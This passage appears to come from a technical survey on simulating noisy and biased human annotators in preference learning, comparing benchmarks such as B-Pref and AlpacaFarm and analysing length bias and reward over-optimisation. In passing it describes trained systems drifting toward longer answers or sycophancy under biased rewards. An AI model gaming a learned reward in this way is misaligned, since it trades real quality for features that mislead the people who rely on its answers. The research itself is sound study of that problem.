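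Experimenters should keep the learner's correction for label errors separate from the annotator that produces them. The formula above is the flip-rate formula with ε = 0.05. Testing such a learner on an oracle with 5% flips would give it the correct error rate in advance, which nobody knows for real people. Bradley-Terry sampling is also a fairly easy test for an uncorrected learner, because the labels follow exactly the rule that the loss assumes, with β absorbed into the scale of the scores.

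Label smoothing changes the labels instead of the prediction formula, replacing each 1 with 0.95 and each 0 with 0.05. If annotators choose A 95% of the time, the correction above treats the missing 5% as random answers and lets the gap grow. Smoothing lowers the target to 90.5%, which shrinks the gap further than the flips already have. Lee and colleagues tried smoothing on a simulated walking robot with a 10% flip rate and 500 queries, and found only marginal gains.

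### B-Pref's annotators

*B-Pref*, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, combines these errors with several other departures from the oracle in one short program. The program takes two clips of equal length, the true reward and five settings, and follows these steps.

1. Add up the true reward over each clip. If even the larger sum is below a skip threshold, return no label, and the learner discards the pair.
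2. If the two sums differ by less than an equality threshold, return a tie, which counts as half a preference for each clip.
3. Otherwise, add up the rewards again, this time multiplying the reward at step t of an H-step clip by γ^(H − t). With γ below 1, later steps count for more. Draw a preference from the Bradley-Terry model with these weighted sums and the constant β.
4. Return this preference with probability 1 − ε and the opposite one with probability ε.

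Accidental flips happen after the first two checks, so they affect only pairs that have passed both. If γ is 1, such a pair gets a wrong label with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)/(1 + exp(β|gap|)). With β = 1, a gap of 2 and ε = 0.1, this probability is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.119, or about 19.5%.

Lee and colleagues built six annotators by starting from the oracle (β infinite, γ = 1, ε and both thresholds 0) and changing one setting at a time:

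| Annotator | Changed setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Often mislabels close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Mislabels one pair in ten, easy or hard |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Gives no label when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | Declares a tie when the clips are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of each clip |

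(The appendix gives ε = 0 for Mistake, which would make it identical to Oracle, so this is presumably a misprint.)

Lee and colleagues set both thresholds at 10% of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip, so the thresholds adjust to each task's reward scale and rise as the policy improves. For example, if a policy receives a total reward of 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average clip of 50 steps has a reward of 25, and both thresholds are 2.5. The Skip annotator then rejects pairs in which both clips have rewards below 2.5, and the Equal annotator declares a tie when the two clips' rewards differ by less than 2.5.

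Myopic imitates a person who remembers the end of a clip best. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the last seven steps carry about half of the total weight, and the first step has less than 1% of the last step's weight. Suppose one robot walks well for 40 steps and then stumbles for 10, while another stumbles for 40 and then walks well for 10, with a reward of 1 for each good step and 0 for each stumble. The true sums are 40 and 10, but the weighted sums are 3.4 and 6.5, so Myopic labels the second robot as better. It gives this pair the same label every time, so repeating the question does not help. Myopic is therefore a bias towards late rewards, even though Lee and colleagues present it alongside the random errors. The bias should matter most when behaviour changes within a clip, and little when a robot walks steadily.

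Setting β = 1 for all tasks is harder to defend than the adaptive thresholds. The walking tasks give a reward of at most 1 per step, so a 50-step clip can total at most 50. If two clips' totals differ by 5, the annotator picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Early in training, when both totals are low, it picks almost at random. Stoc's error rate therefore varies with the task and the stage of training, while Mistake's stays at 10%.

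The scheme is still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five departures from the oracle to test whether its reward-learning method works when feedback is imperfect.

### How the errors affect trained policies

Lee and colleagues tested their annotators on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each combination. They compared two learning methods: PrefPPO, a newer version of Christiano and colleagues' method, and PEBBLE, which starts with unsupervised exploration and relabels all past experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most environments. Both methods worked fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, which never give a wrong label, and both often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues plot the results for Myopic but do not discuss them. Cheng and colleagues call Mistake the most damaging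 annotator in the benchmark and describe the performance drop caused by 10% wrong labels as dramatic.

More surprisingly, Skip and Equal sometimes beat Oracle on the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot. A likely explanation is that an oracle's labels set no limit on the gap in scores, even between two nearly identical clips, while a tie trains the reward model to give both clips similar scores. Another experiment fits this explanation. When the learner chose pairs on which its reward model was uncertain, the Equal annotator declared more ties, yet the policy performed better than with randomly chosen pairs. Forcing an annotator to choose every time can therefore hurt performance, even if its choices are always correct.

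Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, provide a more recent comparison with exact figures. Their method starts from a rough reward that is available before training and uses preference labels only to learn a correction to it. They tried three sources for the rough reward: a hand-written rule based on distances, code from a language model, and a reward learned from demonstrations. The task was to press a button with a robot arm, and the annotators were B-Pref's stochastic one and an oracle with 10% or 15% flips. These were the success rates:

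| Method | Stochastic | 10% flips | 15% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Standard preference learning | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Correction to a hand-written rule | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Correction to language-model code | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Correction to a reward from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

Cao and colleagues explain the difference between the annotators much as the error functions above suggest. The stochastic annotator is noisy only on close comparisons, while constant flips affect easy and hard pairs alike and produce labels "that no reward function can explain".

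The explanation is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it because the stochastic column is not comparable with the other two. It comes from PEBBLE after 300,000 training steps, while the flip columns come from a different method, MRN, after 500,000 steps. The amount of error probably differs too. The button task gives a reward of up to 10 per step, so the total rewards of two 50-step clips can differ by hundreds, and a stochastic annotator with β = 1 labels nearly all such pairs correctly. Cao and colleagues do not report how often it mislabels pairs. A fair test of which kind of error does more harm would use one learning method and choose β so that both annotators make the same number of mistakes.

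The columns for 10% and 15% flips can be compared, and success drops much more between them than averaging alone would predict. Going from 10% to 15% raises the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² from 1.6 to 2.0, equivalent to losing about a quarter of the labels. Yet the success rate of standard preference learning fell from 16.0% to 2.3%, and that of the best new method fell by about half. The poor fit of the Bradley-Terry model and the memorising of wrong labels may both contribute. Errors may also compound during training, since a worse reward model trains a worse policy, and the annotator then has only poor clips to compare. Cheng and colleagues observed part of this process with 30% flips. When their simulated robots switched from free exploration to the learned reward, the noisy reward model reversed some of their earlier progress. The estimate from the flip rate is therefore best treated as a lower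 bound on the damage in this kind of training.

Language-model experiments usually avoid that loop by training the reward model once on a fixed set of pairs. Sun and colleagues used openly available reward models as the true reward and drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, with error rates ranging from 38% at β = 0.5 to 5% at β = 10. Using 40,000 labels in each case, they trained one set of reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss and another as ordinary classifiers, which take one answer at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. To test a reward model, they generated 500 answers to a prompt, used the model to pick one, and measured that answer's true reward.

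The Bradley-Terry models did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose above that, the classifiers' performance fell less. At β = 1, the classifiers also did better for every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. This is surprising because the labels came from the same rule that the Bradley-Terry loss assumes. Evidently, a model trained with the right assumption about the annotator's errors can still do worse than one trained without it when the labels are noisy and limited in number.

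## Adding a directional bias to the labels

An annotator with a directional bias consistently favours some feature other than the true reward, such as length. To simulate one, an experimenter changes the reward that the annotator labels by:

biased reward = r + b · f,

where r is an option's true reward, f measures the favoured feature, and b sets the strength of the bias. The annotator prefers the option with the higher biased reward, while the experimenter still grades the trained system on r alone.

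The constant b is how much quality the annotator will give up for one more unit of f. If f is length in hundreds of words and b is 0.5, the annotator will accept an answer that is half a point worse but a hundred words longer. Because the meaning of b depends on the units of f, a paper should report the share of wrong labels alongside it, as with β.

In the example with quality and length, the biased annotator prefers A whenever q + bℓ is above zero, where q is A's quality advantage over B and ℓ is its length advantage. If b = 1 and A is better by 0.5, the label is correct when A is also longer by 1.2. When A is shorter by 1.2, the biased gap is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and the annotator picks B. The annotator errs only when the better answer is shorter and the length gap, multiplied by b, outweighs the quality gap, so every error favours the longer answer.

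### How often the biased annotator is wrong

The error rate follows from a simple picture. Plot each pair as a point, with the quality gap on the horizontal axis and the length gap on the vertical axis. Because the two gaps are independent and equally spread, the cloud of points looks the same in every direction. The oracle divides it along the line q = 0 and the biased annotator along the line q + bℓ = 0. These lines cross at an angle of arctan(b), and the wrong labels lie in the two wedges between them. Their share of the full circle is

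share of wrong labels = arctan(b) / π.

A b of about 0.32 makes 10% of the labels wrong, and a b of 1 makes 25% wrong. The share stays below 50% however large b gets, because the longer answer is also the better one in half of all pairs.

Real answers rarely meet these assumptions, but an experimenter can label every pair with both the true and the biased reward, count the disagreements, and adjust b until the error rate reaches its target. If longer answers also tend to be better, a given b produces fewer errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between the gaps in length and true reward, a b of 1 gives about 17% wrong labels instead of 25%.

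An experimenter can combine bias with random error by using the Bradley-Terry model to turn the biased rewards into preference probabilities, then sampling each label from those probabilities. The short-sighted annotator in *B-Pref* also labels clips using a modified reward, which gives more weight to the end of a clip.

### The same error rate with random flips

An annotator with a b of 0.32 and an oracle with a 10% flip rate both get one label in ten wrong, but a reward model learns very different things from their labels.

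If each label is +1 for A and −1 for B, we can average the product of label and quality gap over all pairs, and likewise the product of label and length gap. For normally distributed gaps like these, the Bradley-Terry loss gives quality and length weights in the same ratio as these two averages. Flips multiply both averages by 1 − 2ε. The length average was zero under the oracle, so it stays zero, and any weight on length shrinks toward zero as the data grows. With the biased annotator, the ratio of the length average to the quality average is exactly b, and more data does not change it.

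The following table gives the approximate share of new pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly when graded by the true reward:

| Labels | 10% flips | Bias, b = 0.32 | 25% flips | Bias, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% | 6% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 2% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 10% | 0.6% | 25% |

With flips, the remaining errors arise because the wrong labels in a finite sample can favour long or short answers by chance. This imbalance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. The biased columns do not improve with more labels because the reward model has already learned the biased preference in them.

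Accuracy on held-out labels can favour the wrong reward model. At b = 1, a reward model can predict nearly all of the biased annotator's new labels, although a quarter of them are wrong. A reward model that has recovered the true ranking from labels with 25% flips agrees with only 75% of new labels from the same source. A milder form of this problem can occur with real preference data. In the data used by *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the preferred answer is the longer one in 58% of pairs, so a reward model can raise its measured accuracy by favouring longer answers.

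Flipping labels at a constant rate is an imperfect control because it also affects easy pairs, which the biased annotator rarely gets wrong. A closer control keeps the biased rule but replaces each pair's length gap with that of another pair chosen at random. The errors then occur at the same overall rate and depend on the quality gap in the same way, but they no longer favour longer answers. Any remaining difference between the trained systems comes from the direction of the errors.

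This control also shows why a bias is hard to notice. To a researcher who doesn't measure length, the annotator with b = 0.32 looks like a noisy one that errs more often on close pairs. It mislabels about 38% of pairs with a quality gap of 0.1 and 6% of those with a gap of 0.5, much like the Bradley-Terry annotator with β = 5.

### Which biases survive a comparison

A tendency to score everything too high or too low doesn't affect comparisons. If the annotator adds a constant c to every score, the difference is (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c), and c cancels. A bias toward anything that both options share also cancels. An annotator who loves cooking may overrate every recipe, but this has no effect when both answers are recipes for the same dish. The bias does matter when the two answers respond to different prompts, a pairing that Sun and colleagues recommend for getting larger quality gaps.

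Ratings can be distorted by people who consistently score too high or too low. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained models to predict the ratings of simulated people from the scores of several automated judges. In one test, some of the simulated people rated everything up to 2 points too high or too low. In another, ratings varied randomly by 3 points either way. The consistent shifts did more damage than the random variation, and using only a narrow part of the scale did even more. When half of the simulated people gave distorted ratings, R² fell below 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. A study that turns such ratings into preference labels can carry over the bias if a generous person rated one answer and a strict person rated the other.

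A bias also has to be shared to survive averaging over many annotators. Suppose half of them favour long answers with b = 1 and the other half favour short ones just as strongly. Each annotator gets 25% of labels wrong, but the opposite biases cancel, and the reward model gives length no lasting weight. If the split is 60 to 40, the error rate is still 25%, but the reward model gives length a fifth of the weight it gives quality and ranks about 6% of new pairs wrongly.

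Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to annotators whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions. Shifts centred on the annotators' normal judgment act like extra label noise, but shifts that mostly go in one direction remain after averaging, even if each annotator's state is independent of the others'. Correlation between annotators is a separate problem because it reduces the effective number of independent labels. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no data, so it doesn't support any particular value of b.

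Some annotators are less accurate on certain topics or writing styles without preferring either kind of answer. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) classifies such errors as systematic because they are predictable, but in a comparison they can be undirected. For example, an annotator who flips 30% of labels on legal questions and 5% elsewhere makes pair-dependent errors. The reward model will tend to learn smaller gaps between legal answers, but it should still score the better answer higher.

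Length is the usual choice for f because it is easy to measure and easy for a policy to increase. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among preferred answers in human data and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length. The paper also argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. A simulation with a single favoured feature may therefore be too easy, because it leaves out the possibility that correcting for length alone pushes the policy towards another favoured feature, such as flattery. Each additional feature adds one term, giving r + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ and so on.

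A link between length and reward is not always a bias, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on such prompts. To separate bias from a legitimate preference for length, *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on school mathematics problems, which can be answered correctly in few words or many. It counts a preference for length as a bias only if wordiness changes the reward while correctness stays fixed. An experimenter who builds the bias into the labels can make the same distinction by putting any legitimate value of length in r and only the excess in b · f.

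### Position effects

Annotators may also favour whichever option they see first. A simulated annotator can do this by adding a bonus c to the first option's reward. In the example, a bonus of 0.25 makes about 10% of labels wrong. The label is always right when the quality gap is larger than 0.25, but the first option always wins when the gap is smaller.

If the experimenter shuffles the order, each answer is equally likely to get the bonus. Labels on close pairs are then essentially random, and more data removes their effect on the reward model's ranking. *ROPO* (2024), a method for training on noisy preferences, makes a related point about flip rates. Suppose an annotator reverses 4% of labels when the first answer is better and 16% when the second is better. Swapping the answers also swaps the correct label, so with a random order this is equivalent to a 10% flip rate.

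The bonus becomes a directional bias if one system's answers always come first. If two systems' answers are equally good on average, the bonus of 0.25 makes the system shown first win about 60% of comparisons. The reward model scores each answer separately, without information about the order, so it can only fit the extra wins using features that distinguish that system's answers. If those answers contain more bullet points, the model will learn to reward bullet points, even though the annotator's preferences don't depend on them.

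Shuffling takes no extra effort in a simulation. Showing every pair in both orders requires twice as many labels but reveals the effect directly, because this annotator's two labels conflict on exactly those pairs whose gap is smaller than the bonus. The experimenter can treat these pairs as ties.

### What selection does with the bias

A reward model's errors matter once something optimises against it. The simplest case is best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. If quality and length are independent and normally distributed across the answers, the best of 16 by true quality is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is the most that selection can gain on average.

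At b = 1, the learned score weights quality and length equally. The chosen answer gains 1.25 standard deviations of quality, which is 1/√2, or about 71%, of the attainable gain, and 1.25 standard deviations of unwanted length. In general, the chosen answer gets a fraction 1/√(1 + b²) of the attainable quality gain, and its gain in length is b times its gain in quality, with both measured in standard deviations. At b = 0.32, it keeps 95% of the attainable quality gain and adds about 0.55 standard deviations of length. A weak bias is therefore much easier to detect by measuring the favoured feature than by looking for a drop in quality. With enough labels, random flips neither reduce the quality gain nor add length.

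Quality never falls in this example, however many answers the program chooses from. The learned score still gives quality a positive weight, and long answers are no worse on average than short ones, so stronger selection raises both quality and length. The bias only makes quality rise less than it otherwise would. To reproduce the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, where the true reward first rises and then falls, the simulation would need more of the favoured feature to reduce quality.

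Quality and length can be negatively correlated across the available answers. If the correlation is ρ, the change in the chosen answer's average quality has the same sign as 1 + bρ. With b = 2 and ρ = −0.6, this expression is −0.2, so selection makes answers worse from the start. At b = 1 it cannot be negative. The outcome depends on the covariance between quality and the learned score, which is positive when higher-scoring answers tend to be better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a result of the same form for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, where a covariance under the original policy determines which way behaviour drifts.

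True reward can rise and then fall under optimisation if the penalty for excess length is small at moderate lengths but large at extreme ones. Suppose the true reward is quality minus half the square of length, with length measured in standard deviations from a normal answer, but the reward model saw too few extreme answers to learn the penalty and still scores answers by quality plus length. Compared with a randomly chosen answer, the best of 10 gains 0.66 in true reward, the best of 100 gains 0.41, and the best of 1,000 loses 0.12. An experimenter studying over-optimisation under biased labels needs a trade-off of this sort, and should check that it exists before taking a steady rise in quality as evidence of robustness.

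### Biased labels in language-model training

An experimenter can also let a second rule supply some of the labels instead of adding a feature to the reward. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad et al., 2025) describes the data as a mixture in which a share ε of the labels follows a biased preference and the rest follow the true one. Here too, ε is not a flip rate, because the biased preference sometimes agrees with the true one. If the biased rule is "the longer answer wins", it agrees with the true preference on half of the pairs in the example, so a share of 20% produces 10% wrong labels.

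The two constructions differ in which pairs they mislabel. In the mixture, the biased rule ignores quality and sometimes labels a terrible long answer as better than an excellent short one. The mixture still leads to slightly fewer ranking errors in the example. When the biased rule supplies 20% of the labels, the reward model weights length a quarter as heavily as quality and misranks about 8% of new pairs, compared with 10% for the changed reward at the same rate of wrong labels.

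Afzali and colleagues first tested their correction method, CNRPO, on a choice between 20 options. The true reward fell steeply from the first option to the last, and the biased reward rose just as steeply, so any move towards the favoured feature lowered the true reward. They compared CNRPO with DPO, a common method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. CNRPO came closer than DPO to the best policy when the share of biased labels was large, and did about as well when it was small.

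They then trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on preference data with an artificial length bias. CNRPO first learns the bias from a small auxiliary data set in which the bias is strong, then penalises behaviour that resembles it. One of the competitors, rDPO, corrects for random flips. These were the results on 150 prompts, with GPT-4 judging each answer against one from the model before preference training:

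| Method | Tokens per answer, 30% biased | Win rate | Tokens per answer, 50% biased | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 407 | 36% | 418 | 35% |
| rDPO | 450 | 57% | 472 | 58% |
| CNRPO | 363 | 49% | 352 | 46% |

rDPO, which corrects for random label flips, gave the longest answers. The arithmetic above suggests that this correction could not help with length because it rescales the preferences without changing the ratio between length and quality. Yet rDPO also had the highest win rate, so its answers were not clearly worse. Language models used as judges often favour long answers, so this experiment doesn't show whether rDPO improved quality or won only because its answers were longer.

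To create a length bias in an experiment that combined two biases, Afzali and colleagues added pairs whose preferred answer was already much longer. They did not reverse any labels, so many of those labels may have been correct. Over-representing such pairs can teach a model to write at length, but it does not simulate an annotator who makes mistakes. Their harmfulness bias simulates mistakes more directly, because they took pairs in which the rejected answer was much more harmful and reversed the labels. With 15% of such labels, rDPO's harmfulness score (lower is better) was 3.96, against 3.67 for DPO and 2.94 for CNRPO. At 5% and 10%, rDPO was slightly better than DPO.

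### Correcting a bias with a few human labels

CNRPO needs examples of the bias it is meant to remove. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small set of trusted human labels and a large set from a biased annotator. It uses the human labels to estimate how much the biased labels would skew training.

At each training step, a set of labels yields a gradient, the change to the model's weights that would best fit those labels. ABC-Align combines three of them:

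update = h · G_human + p · G_pool + (1 − h − p) · G_same.

G_human comes from the pairs with human labels, G_same from the biased annotator's labels on those same pairs, and G_pool from its labels on the large pool. Setting h = 1 and p = 0 uses only the human labels, while h = 0 and p = 1 uses only the pool. Earlier methods fix h at 1, so the biased annotator's labels affect the update only through p · (G_pool − G_same). This difference averages to zero, so it reduces random variation without adding bias. But the human labels keep their full weight, so with few of them the update stays noisy however large the pool is.

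ABC-Align lets h fall below 1 and accepts some bias in return. If B is the distance between the average biased gradient and the correct one, the update is off by (1 − h) · B on average. With an unlimited pool, the best compromise is

h = B² / (B² + S/n),

where n is the number of human labels and S is the part of their variation that the biased labels cannot predict. With an unbiased annotator, B and h are both zero and the method relies on the pool. A strong bias or a large number of human labels pushes h towards 1. Nobody knows B and S in advance, so the method adjusts h and p during training.

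Frankel and colleagues tested this first on artificial data built almost exactly like the quality-and-length example. Each option has 20 features drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them with random weights. The biased annotator adds a vector of length μ in a random direction to these weights, then labels without noise. They used 50 simulated human labels and 5,000 biased ones. They raised μ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with 25 trials, and graded each reward model on 10,000 new pairs.

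Up to μ = 0.4, ABC-Align nearly matched training on the biased labels alone and beat both training on human labels alone and two corrections that keep h at 1. As μ grew, it gave the human labels more weight and its accuracy declined smoothly. Most of its advantage came from pairs with a small reward gap, where 50 labels provide little information.

These settings make the test easier than it sounds. With 20 standard normal weights, the true weight vector has a length of about 4.5, so even μ = 1 tilts it only slightly. About arctan(1/4.5)/π, or 7%, of the labels are wrong at μ = 1, and fewer than 3% are wrong at μ = 0.4. A model fitting 20 weights to 50 labels will misrank far more pairs, perhaps a fifth. Relying on the biased labels was therefore a good strategy throughout the experiment. μ would have to be about 4.5 to reach the 25% error rate of b = 1 in the quality-and-length example.

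The paper's description of the human labels does not fit its settings either. These labels follow the true reward gap plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. According to the paper, this noise makes roughly 30% of pairs ambiguous, meaning that the noisy label can differ from the correct one. But the reward gap has a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the noise reverses only arctan(0.5/6.3)/π, or about 2.5%, of labels. The main text mentions the Bradley-Terry model instead, but drawing labels from it would still give only about 8% errors. The 30% might describe pairs that are close in some loose sense, but it is not the share of labels that the noise reverses. The simulated humans are in effect very reliable annotators who gave very few labels.

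The method also did well on real preference data. Frankel and colleagues kept the original labels on a small fraction of about 78,000 pairs and replaced the rest with flipped or biased ones, then trained only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter model. With 1% of labels kept and 20% of the others flipped, ABC-Align ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly. PP-SSL, one of the methods that fix h at 1, ranked 70% correctly, and training on the kept labels alone gave 64%. The flips did not favour any feature, so this comparison tests random error rather than directional bias.

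For directional bias, they took labels from smaller reward models, whose disagreements with people reportedly concentrate on wordiness and formatting. Here they kept 5% of the human labels:

| Source of the biased labels | Agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
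| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Once agreement falls to 66%, pooling all the labels without correction does worse than ignoring the biased ones, as expected of errors that more data cannot remove. The last row is puzzling. An untrained scoring layer that agrees with people half the time should add almost no information, and by the paper's theory ABC-Align should fall back on the human labels. Instead, ABC-Align scored 5 points higher than the human labels alone. It also did better with the second source than with the more accurate first one. The table gives no margins of error, so differences of a few points may be chance or a side effect of how the method changes training. The sources also differ in both error rate and direction of bias, and the table cannot separate the two.

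### Systematic shifts in graded labels

Some data sets record how strongly an annotator prefers one answer to another, for example from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on such labels by learning thresholds that divide the reward gap into levels. The paper reports that this method is robust to "systematic shift noise" and more sensitive to random noise, which seems to contradict the discussion above.

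The way the labels were shifted explains this. Each corrupted label moved one level up or down with equal probability, stopping at the ends of the scale. A label of +1 became 0 or +2, and a label of −3 became −2 or stayed at −3. These shifts have no net direction. They can turn a weak preference into a tie, or a tie into a weak preference, but never a preference for A into a preference for B. In the random condition, each corrupted label became any of the seven levels with equal probability, which reverses a clear preference three times in seven.

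Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 84.3% without corruption:

| Share of labels corrupted | Shifted by one level | Replaced at random | Preferences reversed by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

The comparison is between shifting labels, which reverses no preferences, and replacing them at random, which reverses many. Even when every label is shifted, the average label across similar pairs stays close to its original level, except near the ends of the scale. The model scored higher with all labels shifted than with three quarters of them shifted, so differences of up to about 4 points probably mean little. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, accuracy was 65.4% without corruption, between 64.7% and 67.3% with shifted labels, and as low as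 45.2% with random replacement.

The formula used by Afsharrad and colleagues does not produce annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, although they present the shifts as a model of such annotators. An annotator who always overstates would turn +1 into +2 and −1 into −2. The learned thresholds could plausibly compensate for that, because moving them changes how large a reward gap counts as a strong preference without changing which answer is better. An annotator who raised every label by one level would favour whichever answer came first. The version of the method tested here could not fully compensate for this because it forces the thresholds to be symmetric around zero, but another version in the paper has separate thresholds for each side.

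Neither version could absorb a bias that depends on the answers' content. Suppose an annotator raises the label by one level when the first answer is longer and lowers it when the first answer is shorter. To absorb this bias, the same threshold would have to move in opposite directions for different pairs, but the thresholds are the same for all pairs. The reward model would instead fit these labels by giving weight to length, as it does with ordinary preference labels. Afsharrad and colleagues did not test such an annotator, and their robustness results give no reason to expect that their method would resist one.

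## Using a language model as the simulated annotator

In the simulations so far, the experimenter programs every error into the annotator. When a language model labels the pairs instead, the experimenter no longer knows which labels are wrong. The procedure is short:

1. Write instructions for judging answers, usually with a few example comparisons.
2. Add the user's request and the two answers, in random order.
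3. Ask the model to choose one in a fixed format that a program can read.
4. Store the choice as a preference label. If the reply contains no choice, repeat the query or drop the pair.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) present the best-known simulator of this kind in *AlpacaFarm*. They found that ChatGPT often did not choose between the answers, even when explicitly told to. Asking it for a short explanation and a true-or-false field helped.

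A setting called temperature controls how much a model's replies vary. At 0 the model gives the same label nearly every time, and at 1 the label may change between runs. Temperature gives the experimenter some control over random error, but it doesn't set the error rate directly, as ε does in a scripted annotator. Directional errors are harder to control because they can come from the model's training, the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, raises the concern that language models compress human disagreement and rely on opaque priors. Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated annotators preferred the first answer shown and answers written by the same model as the annotator, and they acknowledge that there may be other biases they did not find. Shuffling the answers removes the order bias on average.

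### AlpacaFarm's thirteen annotators

AlpacaFarm is a test bed for comparing methods that learn from preference labels. Dubois and colleagues trained the language model LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example answers, then used it to generate pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Both crowdworkers and simulated annotators labelled these pairs, so the same method could be trained on either kind of label.

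The simulator has 13 annotators. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Annotators that share a model differ in their prompts, example comparisons, output formats and the number of pairs they label per query. One GPT-4 annotator is instructed to favour long answers and another to favour short ones. All 13 run at a temperature of 1.

For training, the simulator also reverses 25% of the labels. It does this by replacing half of all labels with coin tosses, which has the same effect and saves money because those labels need no query. A thousand labels cost $6 this way, compared with $12 without flips and $300 from crowdworkers. The pool without flips also grades the trained models by comparing their answers to 805 instructions with Davinci003's. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins.

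Dubois and colleagues checked the labels against the majority vote of three crowdworkers. The pool without flips agreed with the majority on 65% of pairs, and a fourth crowdworker agreed on 66%. By the flip-rate formula, reversing a quarter of the labels lowers the pool's agreement to about 58%. The similar rates for the unflipped pool and the fourth crowdworker don't show that they make the same errors, because people disagreed so often on this task that a simulated annotator could reach 65% with quite different errors. One GPT-4 prompt reached 68%, more than a typical person, but its labels varied far less than people's.

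The choice of crowdworkers may also have helped a little. Dubois and colleagues kept the 16 of 34 candidates whose labels best matched the researchers' own on a qualification test. They later removed one whose labels agreed with GPT-4's only about half the time, which made the remaining group slightly more like the simulator.

In another comparison, the majority of four simulated annotators differed from the majority of four people on 38% of pairs, or 35% with random flips. The paper calls these rates low, which is defensible because a second panel of four people would probably differ from the first on 30% to 35% of pairs, judging by how often individuals disagreed. However, random flips cannot bring a majority closer to human opinion, so the drop from 38% to 35% suggests these estimates are uncertain by several points.

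The simulated annotators' style preferences were close to those of crowdworkers. Crowdworkers chose the longer answer in 62% of pairs, and the simulated annotators did so in 64%. For answers containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%.

### Over-optimisation as a test of realism

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether the simulated labels affect training as human labels do. They trained reward models on labels from crowdworkers, from the pool with flips, and from a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. They then optimised against each reward model with increasing strength, using best-of-n selection, PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and expert iteration, which trains a model on answers selected by best-of-n. People graded the models trained on human labels, the pool without flips graded those trained on the pool's labels, and GPT-4 graded those trained on its own labels.

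Win rates rose and then fell with human labels and with the noisy pool, as they do under over-optimisation, but kept rising with GPT-4's labels. In the GPT-4 simulation, picking the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. A researcher who relied on GPT-4's labels would have concluded that it was safe to optimise for much longer than it was.

Dubois and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how much the labels varied. They measured this as the share of labels that differ from the majority of three other labels on the same pair:

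| Source of labels | Variability | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool with 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes |
| Pool without flips | 0.26 | No |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

They then used best-of-n selection to separate the two sources of variability, the pool of annotators and the label flips. The pool without flips showed no over-optimisation, while a single GPT-4 prompt with flips seemed to show it. The effect was strongest with both, but most of it came from the flips. Using 13 annotators instead of one was therefore not enough to reproduce the human pattern.

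Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation. The flip rate was therefore not an independent estimate of human error, and the simulator's agreement with the human curves on this point is partly a result of tuning.

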